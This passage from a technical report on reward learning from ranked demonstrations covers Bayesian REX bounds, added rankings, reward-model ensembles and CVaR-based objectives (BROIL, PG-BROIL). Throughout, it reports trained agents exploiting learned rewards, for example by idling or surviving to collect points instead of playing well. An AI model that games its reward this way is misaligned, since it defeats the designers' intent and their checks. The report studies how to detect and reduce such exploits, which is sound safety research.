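A researcher also played Beam Rider in different styles, in four recordings of 1,000 steps each. The *adversarial* player moved and fired as much as possible while trying not to hit any enemies. The *pessimal* player steered into enemy fire without shooting.

| Beam Rider player | True score | Mean predicted return | 0.05-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
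| Good | 1,092 | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Bad | 396 | 10.7 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial | 176 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Pessimal | 0 | 6.6 | 0.8 |

Both measures rank all four recordings correctly. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence that the learned reward favors destroying enemies over merely flying around and shooting. Because the recordings are equally long, a survival bias can't explain the ranking, but there is only one recording of each style.

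A similar player in Space Invaders fired but deliberately missed every alien, and survived for 867 steps. That recording scored 0 but had a bound of 29.9, higher than the 18.6 of a player who stood still, fired rapidly and scored 210. After the team cut the recordings to 600 steps, the first player's bound fell to 11.3, the lowest of the seven that remained, and the second player's fell to 17.1.

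On Enduro, the four human recordings also had equal lengths, and the bound ranked them sensibly. The best player, who scored 177, had a bound of −113.2, and a player who rammed other cars had −214.3. But the best player's bound was well below those of the No-Op policy (−31.7), which played for nearly the same number of steps, and policy A (48.2), which scored 7.3. The human and automated results appear to come from the same sampled rewards, and if so, the method rated competent human driving below doing nothing. All the demonstrations came from a PPO agent, and a person's driving may look different. The bound was therefore more reliable for comparing players of one kind than for comparing people with trained agents.

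### Adding one or two rankings

When the sampled rewards disagree about a policy, a designer can resolve the disagreement by ranking a recording of that policy. For Breakout, Brown and colleagues recorded one game by the 401-point policy and one by No-Op. They ranked the first above all 12 demonstrations and the second below them, then sampled the weights again. The two recordings added 25 pairs to the original 66. For Seaquest, they added only a 3,000-step segment of No-Op.

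| Game | Policy | True score | 0.05-VaR before | 0.05-VaR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | A | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Breakout | D | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breakout | trained on learned reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Breakout | No-Op | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Seaquest | A | 338.6 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| Seaquest | D | 887.6 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest | No-Op | 0 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

Both corrections are large. The added recordings differ from the demonstrations much more than the demonstrations differ from each other, so each added recording rules out many rewards that the original ranking allowed. In Seaquest, a long recording at the bottom of the ranking also makes the order hard to explain by survival alone. Policy D's mean predicted return fell from 55.8 to 3.2, which supports the view that the original reward was mostly a count of steps played. The corrected predictions separated policy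 A from the others but gave B a slightly higher bound than D, although D scores slightly more.

These tests are not independent, because the policies whose bounds improved most are the ones the researchers had just ranked. Policies A to D in Breakout were not added to the rankings, and they kept their correct order. But the researchers reported no new policy trained on the corrected reward, so nobody knows whether PPO would have found a different exploit. When Tien and colleagues added new comparisons over 50 rounds in a robot task, the policy still performed poorly. Resampling 64 weights from scratch may work better than their method of briefly updating the whole network, but it can't add a feature that the frozen network lacks.

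The researchers also knew what to look for when they chose the added recordings. They wrote No-Op because they suspected a survival bias, and they knew from the game score that the other policy was good. On a real task, someone would have to train the policy, watch it, and recognize what it was doing.

### Features, sampling and accurate rankings

Brown and colleagues state that the bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random walk explores the posterior quickly, and the preferences are accurate.

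Features matter most, because no choice of weights can reward or penalize something the features don't represent. With features trained without the ranking loss, policies scored 0 on Enduro and less than 181 on Beam Rider, where the average demonstration scored 686. The paper lists detecting a missing feature as future work.

The team also tested the method in small grid worlds, giving it the four correct features and random runs ranked by their true return. On average, the resulting policy's return fell short of the best possible by 1.779 with two ranked runs, 0.421 with five, 0.019 with ten and 0.006 with twenty. With optimal runs ranked above random ones, the loss was still 0.034 after thirty optimal runs, so runs of varied quality helped more than expert examples. Ten ranked runs were nearly enough for four known features, but the Atari experiments used 64 learned ones.

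The second assumption is that the walk explores enough of the posterior. If it explores only a small part, the samples are too similar and the bound is too high. Brown and Niekum judged that the walk was exploring quickly after plotting three randomly chosen weights out of 65, which is a limited check. As for the third assumption, the rankings in these Atari experiments came from the game score and contained no errors, but human rankings might contain some.

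### Choosing comparisons when the data mislead

A designer can look for the most informative comparisons before a policy misbehaves. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* tests this when the learner can request comparisons only between recordings it already has. Its benchmark has six small grid tasks, each with a misleading cue. In three, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so calm water accompanies success in recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stays there. If the reward were for calm water, the agent could earn it by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the cue is a position or color that matches the goal 90% of the time in training but not in testing.

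The recordings came from a nearly random policy, a half-trained one and an expert, and poor runs made up at most 10% of the data. The small share of poor runs mimics settings where failures are harmful, but it also removes much of the evidence that would show a cue is misleading.

The paper's method, Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC), keeps a list of recordings sorted from best to worst. Its reward model is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. At each step, the method draws $M = 10$ sets of weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ and picks the recording whose place in the list would say most about which of them is right. If $P(k \mid \theta_i)$ is the probability that the recording belongs at position $k$ under $\theta_i$, and $\bar P(k)$ is the average of these probabilities over the ten draws, the *information gain* is

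$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_k P(k \mid \theta_i)\,\log\frac{P(k \mid \theta_i)}{\bar P(k)}$$

This is zero when every draw gives the same probabilities. It is high when each draw is confident but they disagree.

A person then places the chosen recording in the ranked list by comparing it with a few others. The list holds at most 30 recordings, so this takes about five questions. The recording's position then shows how it compares with all the others. Sorting 30 recordings takes at least 108 yes-or-no answers and yields up to 435 pairwise comparisons.

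With 300 questions on the easier tasks and 600 on the harder ones, IMPEC had a higher average return than random comparisons in all six tasks. On the task with lava, the average return was 17.65 with IMPEC and 8.70 with random comparisons, and the standard deviations over five training runs were 1.97 and 12.83. The statistical evidence is modest, since only one of the six differences has a p-value below 0.05.

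In a further test with 25 runs per variant, IMPEC's advantage depended on its sorted list. Two runs failed with IMPEC and six with random comparisons. Six also failed when the researchers kept the choice by information gain but dropped the sorted list, so choosing uncertain comparisons was no better by itself than choosing at random. The paper also reports that random comparisons needed ten times as much data to become as consistent as IMPEC, but that figure counts only IMPEC's 150 initial pairs. Counting all 300 of IMPEC's questions gives a ratio of five.

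*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why uncertainty can be a poor guide here. A model that has learned a misleading cue is confidently wrong wherever the cue and the true cause disagree, so a method that queries uncertain cases never selects those. In the first round of Breakout results, No-Op's bound was about 40 below its mean and the good policy's was about 470 below, so a search for uncertainty would have picked the good policy and probably missed the idle No-Op policy. In Beam Rider, the same search would have found No-Op immediately.

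### Comparisons aimed at exploits

Some recent methods look for the misleading feature itself. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) notes that active methods usually choose comparisons to save labels or reduce uncertainty. It instead chooses pairs of equally good options, based on how much each pair would change a model's reliance on misleading features. A tie between two answers of different lengths, for example, is evidence that length doesn't matter. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a choice alone does not reveal the reason for it, and recommends asking for reasons and varying one factor at a time. Hwang and colleagues' experiments with reasons attached to comparisons support asking for reasons. These proposals need someone to name the feature or supply the reason, which is easier for the length of an answer than for the pixels of a game.

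Training a policy on the reward is a more direct way to find an exploit, because nobody has to guess it in advance. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one language model to exploit a frozen reward model and a second, the auditor, to recognize the exploits. During the final training, the auditor lowers the reward for answers that look like exploits, without changing the reward model. However, the auditor is also a learned model, so it might be exploited too. Tien and colleagues believe their agent exploited a classifier they had added for a similar purpose.

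*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* collects new preferences instead. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between its runs and those of a reference policy, which need not be good, and fits a correction to the reward. When the current reward ranks two runs wrongly, the correction could raise the better run's reward or lower the worse run's, and the training loss favors lowering. When the loss did not favor lowering rewards, the corrected reward overrated the reference policy's mediocre actions.

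The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks, including the traffic task in which cars block a highway ramp. It matched or outperformed every alternative given the same number of preferences. One alternative, which collected preferences on the pairs where several reward models disagreed most, needed more preferences and gave unstable results. The method also worked with an untrained reference policy. However, the researchers simulated the preferences from the true reward and averaged only three training runs for each result. The starting rewards were hand-written, so the experiments don't show how well the method would repair a reward learned from 12 recordings. With ranked demonstrations, the recordings could serve as the reference, much as they did when Brown and colleagues added No-Op to the Breakout ranking.

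Ranking one new game against 12 others may take a person only a few minutes, far less than answering the thousands of questions in the earlier Atari work with human feedback. But each round requires training a policy, which took 50 million frames per game in Brown and colleagues' experiments, and one round may not be enough. When the researchers trained policies on the repaired rewards for longer, performance held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

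## Ensembles and training objectives that allow for uncertainty

New rankings repair a reward only after someone has seen a policy exploit it. Designers who have several plausible rewards can use the differences between them earlier. They can train on the average of the rewards, or compare the rewards' predictions for a finished policy, as the 0.05-VaR does. They can also include the differences in the training objective, so that a policy gains little from behavior that only some of the rewards favor.

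### Averaging five networks

Brown and colleagues trained one T-REX reward network per Atari game, but five for each of three simulated robots. The robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and the four-legged Ant, must move forward as fast as possible without falling. The team saved a PPO agent's policy 100 times early in its training, recorded 1,000 steps from each saved policy, and ranked only the worst of these recordings.

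The team trained each network on its own random pairs of 50-step clips, hoping to prevent overfitting. They divided each network's output by its standard deviation, so that no network dominated because of its scale, and averaged the five. They then added the simulator's standard penalty on the robot's control signals. PPO did not learn to move forward from that penalty alone. The table gives the distance traveled.

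| Robot | Recordings ranked | Best demonstration | T-REX | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 199.11 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 15.94 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 15.94 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 15.94 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 182.23 |
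| Ant | worst 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 182.23 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Ant with 40 recordings, where it covered less than a seventh of the best demonstration's distance. The team notes that learned and true return correlated less strongly for this robot. They report no runs with a single network, so it is unclear how much averaging over networks contributed to the successes.

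### Errors that averaging removes

Suppose that each network's error in a given state has standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the errors of any two networks have correlation $\rho$. The average of $K$ networks then has an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces the errors they make separately but not the errors they share. If the errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation of the error to 45% of a single network's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five networks reduce it to 77%, and a hundred reduce it only to 71%.

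The variance between the networks' outputs is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ on average, so their disagreement measures only the errors they don't share and is zero when they all make the same mistake.

Averaging also gives limited protection against a single bad network, because training pushes the policy toward states where the average is too high. Suppose that only one of five networks makes the error in the earlier example, where a state's reward is 10 too high. The average is still 2 too high, which is twice what perfect play earns per step. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) likewise warns that, with language models, a policy can exploit one faulty member even when the others are accurate.

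### Ensembles and dropout on Atari

In an appendix, the Bayesian REX team compared their method with two cheaper ways of estimating uncertainty. One was an ensemble of five T-REX networks with different starting weights and different training clips. The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network while randomly switching off half of the weights in its last layer. To get a range of predictions, Brown and colleagues repeated the calculation with 50 random selections of weights. They first trained PPO on each kind of reward and measured the game score:

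| Game | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,870.3 | 5,504.7 | 5,925.0 | 7,243.1 |
| Breakout | 393.1 | 390.7 | 253.7 | 52.6 |
| Enduro | 135.0 | 487.7 | 281.5 | 111.8 |
| Seaquest | 606.0 | 734.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 961.3 | 1,118.8 | 1,164.8 | 387.5 |

No method did best everywhere. The ensemble scored zero on Seaquest, while a policy trained with the original single T-REX network scored 747.3. The comparison is inexact because 747.3 was the best of three runs, but averaging did not guarantee a usable reward.

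The team also computed 0.05-VaR bounds with each method. The methods use different scales, so the bounds can only be compared within a method. Policy D is again the strongest of the four partly trained policies.

| Game | Bayesian REX: D | Bayesian REX: No-Op | Ensemble: D | Ensemble: No-Op | Dropout: D | Dropout: No-Op |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 31.5 | −1,557.1 | −304.0 | −5,643.7 | 11.0 | −3,385.7 |
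| Breakout | 6.2 | 1.0 | −2,140.0 | −95,987.2 | 28.5 | 3,912.4 |
| Enduro | 192.9 | −31.7 | 270.3 | −3,875.9 | 422.3 | 849.8 |
| Seaquest | 25.3 | 842.5 | −837.3 | −28,209.7 | 214.2 | 10,478.5 |
| Space Invaders | 63.8 | 3.8 | 9.0 | −311.9 | 15.6 | −8.6 |

The ensemble ranks No-Op below policy D in every game, so it appears to do best. But it also ranks D below the weakest policy, A, in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, where D scores about 3 to 24 times as many points as A.

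Game length explains much of this. In Breakout, No-Op's mean predicted return was 0.39 lower than policy A's for every additional step it played. Two policies that scored about 390 and 400 points also played much longer than A, and their predicted returns were 0.40 and 0.37 lower per additional step. The ensemble gave both No-Op and the two best policies low predicted returns because their games were long.

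The dropout network had the opposite bias to the ensemble. In Breakout it predicted a reward between 0.051 and 0.061 per step for every policy, so its predicted return was nearly proportional to the number of steps. This difference fits the earlier derivation. The ensemble learned from clips of equal length, which allow a constant per-step reward of either sign, while the dropout network learned from whole recordings, which favor a positive constant.

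Another weakness of the ensemble's bound is that it mixes uncertainty about the reward with variation between games. The team ran 100 games of each policy through each network, subtracted each network's average for policy A, and took the 5th percentile of all the predictions. If the bound reflected only uncertainty about the reward, A's own bound would be zero. It was −119.5 in Beam Rider and −506.3 in Breakout, entirely because the predictions for A varied from game to game.

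### Why agreement is weak evidence

Networks trained on the same ranked demonstrations can share errors for many reasons. The five T-REX networks were trained on different clips, but the clips came from the same 12 recordings. If better players in those recordings also lived longer, living longer predicts the label for every network. T-REX also requires the preferred clip to start no earlier than the other one, which gives every network elapsed time as an additional cue.

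Processing after training can also add an error that all the networks share. For example, T-REX's sigmoid would make every network give a positive reward for each additional step of survival. Five such networks would all score hiding above dying, even if each had learned a different reward.

The dropout results show that dropout can assign high confidence to an error its samples share. The 50 random selections of weights all came from one network trained on one set of recordings. In Seaquest, No-Op's bound was 49 times policy D's, so nearly all 50 favored doing nothing.

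Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward model ensembles for language models reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members make similar errors. The natural remedy for ranked play is to make the members differ more, for example by training each on recordings from a different kind of player. A bigger ensemble trained on the same 12 games would mostly reduce errors that were already easy to remove.

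### Conditional value at risk

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL; Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) includes uncertainty about the reward in the training objective. The 0.05-VaR is a poor quantity to maximize because it ignores how bad the outcomes below the 5th percentile are, and because finding the policy with the highest VaR is NP-hard in general.

They use *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) instead, which is the average of the worst outcomes. Let $X$ be a policy's return under a randomly drawn candidate reward, and let $\alpha$ be the confidence level. With $\alpha = 0.95$, CVaR is the policy's average return under the 5% of candidates that rate it lowest. For a finite list of candidates, the cutoff may fall in the middle of one, and a formula handles this case:

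$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{z}\left(z - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{E}\big[\max(0,\, z - X)\big]\right)$$

BROIL then looks for the policy that maximizes a mixture of the average case and the bad cases:

$$\lambda\,\mathbf{E}\big[J(\pi \mid R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J(\pi \mid R)\big]$$

The expectation and the CVaR are taken over the candidate rewards $R$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary training on the mean reward, as in Bayesian REX, while $\lambda = 0$ considers only the worst cases.

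### A worked case

The maze from the beginning of the report has three candidate rewards that fit the ranking. Suppose a designer gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and sets $\alpha = 0.8$, so that CVaR averages the worst 20%. The agent can repeat the best recording or play like an expert.

| Play | 1 per coin (60%) | 0.1 per doorway (30%) | 0.5 per doorway, minus 1 per coin (10%) | Mean | CVaR |
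|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recording | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6.9 | 3 |
| Expert play | 20 | 3 | −5 | 12.4 | −1 |

For expert play, the worst 20% combines the 10% chance of −5 with 10% from the candidate that gives 3, for an average of −1. The objective is $13.4\lambda - 1$ for expert play and $3.9\lambda + 3$ for the best recording, so the agent plays like an expert only if $\lambda$ is above 0.42. With a smaller $\lambda$, the agent is more cautious and copies the recording, even though expert play scores much higher under the most probable reward.

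Suppose the agent can also walk back and forth through one doorway a thousand times. Its returns under the three candidates are 0, 100 and 500, with a mean of 80 and a CVaR of 0. This exploit scores higher than expert play at every value of $\lambda$, so no setting produces expert play. It also scores higher than the best recording whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.04, because its returns under two improbable candidates are so high that even a tiny weight on the mean favors it.

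The example depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing the third candidate by 10 would not change how it ranks the plays, but it would lower the exploit's mean from 80 to 35. Brown and colleagues rescale each candidate's weights to length 1, which removes such arbitrary differences. Rescaling does not limit how often a policy can collect a feature such as a doorway.

### Small tests of BROIL

In one experiment, a factory must decide whether to replace parts in aging machines. The cost of doing nothing is usually low but has a small chance of being very high, and that chance grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled rewards and $\alpha = 0.99$, the policy for $\lambda = 1$ never replaced anything. The policy for $\lambda = 0$ always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in machines at the two middle stages. Small reductions in expected return led to large improvements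 in CVaR.

Another experiment used a grid of white and red cells and a single demonstration that avoided red. The demonstrator never visited the top right corner, from which the shortest way out crosses red. The policy optimized for the mean reward took that route. At $\lambda = 0$, the policy depended on how the team measured performance. With the plain return, it crossed one red cell, because walking farther over white cells might also lower the return. With the return minus the demonstrator's return, it avoided red.

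BROIL had higher expected return and higher CVaR than two earlier methods in the grid. The team measured both over the sampled rewards, so the comparison assumes that the samples cover the true reward. BROIL also needs a complete model of how actions change the state. It solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop, but an Atari game has far too many states for it.

### Training with policy gradients

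Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (PG-BROIL), adapted the objective to reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO. In each round, the program plays some games with the current policy and computes its return $v_i$ under every candidate reward. It finds the cutoff $z^*$ from the CVaR formula and then improves the policy on a weighted mixture of the candidates, in which candidate $i$ with probability $p_i$ has the weight

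$$p_i\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[v_i \le z^*]\right)$$

The last factor is 1 for the candidates under which the policy currently does worst and 0 for the rest. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the worst candidates get a factor of 4.8 and the others 0.8. The method needs no more games than ordinary PPO because the program scores the same games under each candidate.

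TrashBot, one of the tests, closely resembles the problem of ranked demonstrations. A robot should pick up trash in a white area and stay out of the gray area around it. A person steered the robot to produce three pairs of recordings and marked the better one in each. Being in the white area went along with better recordings but did not cause the preference. The team drew 20 candidate rewards with Bayesian REX and measured 100-step episodes, averaged over ten training runs:

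| Training method | Trash collected | Steps in the gray area |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the better recordings | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Single most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Mean of the sampled rewards | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 |

The most likely reward gave a small positive weight to being in the white area, and its policy mostly stayed there to collect that reward. The mean reward gave about equal weight to the white area and to trash. But many of the sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, so a cautious policy could not rely on the white area for reward and had to collect trash.

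If the 20 samples count equally, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ is the return under the worst one. The result therefore depended on the samples disagreeing about the spurious correlate. If all 20 had given the white area a positive weight, CVaR would not have discouraged loitering there. The reported result also uses the best of several values of $\lambda$, which a designer could not identify without the true reward. Results varied, and in an appendix comparison the robot collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the gray area.

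In another test, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the training environment contained a region that no demonstration had entered. The sampled weights for that region ranged from −1 to 1. The policy trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 of 200 steps in the region, and the policy trained on the most likely reward spent 28.4. PG-BROIL's policy spent 1.7 steps there and 102.0 at the target, where the mean-reward policy spent 94.5.

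Javed and colleagues also tried PG-BROIL on the Atari game Boxing with three comparisons. It scored 23.9 on average, and no other method averaged more than 1.7. But the reward used three hand-written features, which recorded whether the player hit the opponent, got hit, or kept away, so the result doesn't show how the objective would handle features a network learned from 12 recordings. The team lists learning from the screen as future work.

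### Ensembles for language models

A reward model for language usually scores a whole answer once, so designers can combine the scores of several models for each answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ models. Here $\bar R$ is the average score and $c$ is the strength of a penalty.

| Rule | Combined reward |
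|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar R$ |
| Worst case | $\min_i R_i$ |
| Variance penalty | $\bar R - c\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2$ |

Suppose five models give an ordinary answer the same score. Four of them give a strange answer that score too, but the fifth scores it $x$ points higher. The mean favors the strange answer by $0.2x$, while the worst case gives it no advantage. The variance is $0.16x^2$, so the variance penalty cancels the advantage in the mean only if $x$ is at least $1.25/c$. With $c = 0.1$, the policy can still gain from errors smaller than 12.5 points, so the penalty works best against large errors.

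The worst-case rule protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overestimate the answer, but only if the models' scores share a zero point. Comparisons don't determine that zero point. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', the minimum nearly always comes from that model, and the designer is in effect using a single reward. Dividing by the standard deviation, as T-REX does, does not fix this. The designer also has to shift each model's scores, for example so that they average zero on the ranked data.

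In a game, taking the ensemble's minimum reward at every step is more pessimistic than taking its lowest total. Suppose one reward function gives a point on odd steps and another gives a point on even steps. Both give a policy 500 points over 1,000 steps, but the minimum is zero at every step, so the policy earns nothing. BROIL avoids this by comparing total returns.

Ensembles also need more memory and computation than a single reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that this holds for large reward models even when designers fine-tune only a small part of each, and proposes estimating the uncertainty of a single trained model instead. This matters less for T-REX, since its reward networks are small and most of the computation goes into training the policy.

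### Penalties for leaving the data

A penalty on unfamiliar behavior does not need several rewards. Let $\pi_0$ be a reference policy and $d_0$ its state distribution, and let $w(s) = d_\pi(s)/d_0(s)$ be the ratio of the new policy's visits to the reference policy's. The *chi-squared divergence* between them is

$$\chi^2 = \mathbf{E}_{s \sim d_0}\big[(w(s)-1)^2\big]$$

Its square root is the quantity $s$ in the bound of Bakshi and Bose, with states in place of plans. The same two-line argument gives

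$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{learned gain} - \sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where both gains are average rewards per step relative to the reference policy, and $\sigma_\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the reward's error over the reference policy's states. Suppose that training maximizes the right-hand side. Staying with the reference policy gives zero, so the best policy must give at least zero, and its true reward is no lower than the reference policy's. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, provided that the designer knows a limit on $\sigma_\epsilon$.

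*Correlated Proxies* recommends penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the states visited by the new policy and a reference policy, instead of the usual KL divergence between their actions. A policy can reach very different states through a few unusual choices, which add little to the KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy enters a side room at the start of one game in 10,000 and stays there, and the new policy always enters it. The KL divergence over the whole game is only $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, but the chi-squared divergence between the states the two policies visit is 9,999, because the new policy spends all its time where the reference policy almost never goes.

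For ranked demonstrations, the obvious reference policy is the demonstrator, but penalizing departures from it conflicts with the method's aim of outperforming the demonstrator. The ratio is infinite in any state the demonstrator never reaches, so a strict penalty forbids reaching the top rows of bricks in Breakout just as it forbids an exploit. A weak penalty may not help either. Tien and colleagues estimated a similar penalty with a classifier, and performance got worse at every strength they tried.

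One variant of BROIL offers a compromise, which is to measure each policy's return relative to the demonstrator's. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the difference under candidate $i$ is

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,\big(\mu_j(\pi) - \mu_j(\mathcal{D})\big)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the candidate's weight on feature $j$, and $\mu_j$ is how much of the feature the policy or the demonstrations collect. A feature that the policy collects as often as the demonstrator adds no risk, however uncertain its weight. Javed and colleagues point out that the policy can still outperform the demonstrator by collecting more of the features whose weights are well established. It only has to imitate where the candidates disagree.

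### What caution costs

Extrapolation means doing things that the ranking provides little information about, and a cautious objective penalizes this. Javed and colleagues show the effect in a simple navigation task, where a robot can cross a region that gives a bonus of 5 on average but has a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. At high values of $\lambda$ the robot cut straight through the region, and at low values it took a longer path around. At $\lambda = 0$ training became unstable, and the policy was worse than the one for $\lambda = 0.2$ in both expected return and CVaR.

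The Bayesian REX results allow a rough estimate of how much caution Atari games would tolerate. They do not include CVaR, so this calculation uses the 0.05-VaR in its place, which is never lower:

| Game | Choice | Values of $\lambda$ that pick the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | policy D or No-Op | below about 0.97 |
| Breakout | policy D (41 points) or a policy with 401 points | above about 0.81 |
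| Seaquest | policy D or No-Op | none |

In Beam Rider, a little caution is enough to reject No-Op. In Breakout, a designer who put more than about a fifth of the weight on the bad cases would turn down a tenfold improvement. In Seaquest, No-Op has both the higher mean and the higher bound, so this kind of caution can't help. A real training run would also search through far more than two policies, and could find exploits that no one has evaluated.

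The best $\lambda$ in the PG-BROIL experiments was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing, and the team used 0.15 for the robot arm. The confidence level $\alpha$ also matters, since $\lambda$ had almost no effect on behavior when $\alpha$ was 0.8 or less. The designer cannot determine these values from the rankings. Raychev and colleagues found that the weakest constraint worked best for their language models, but a designer can find the best constraint only by measuring the true reward or a stand-in for it.

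A designer can lose less to caution by asking for a ranking whenever it holds back a policy that looks promising. In Breakout, adding two recordings was enough to correct the bound of the 401-point policy. Objectives like BROIL's could then keep the policy away from unfamiliar behavior until someone has judged an example of it. Seaquest is harder because the candidate rewards consistently scored doing nothing highly, so their predictions would not have prompted a designer to ask for a ranking.
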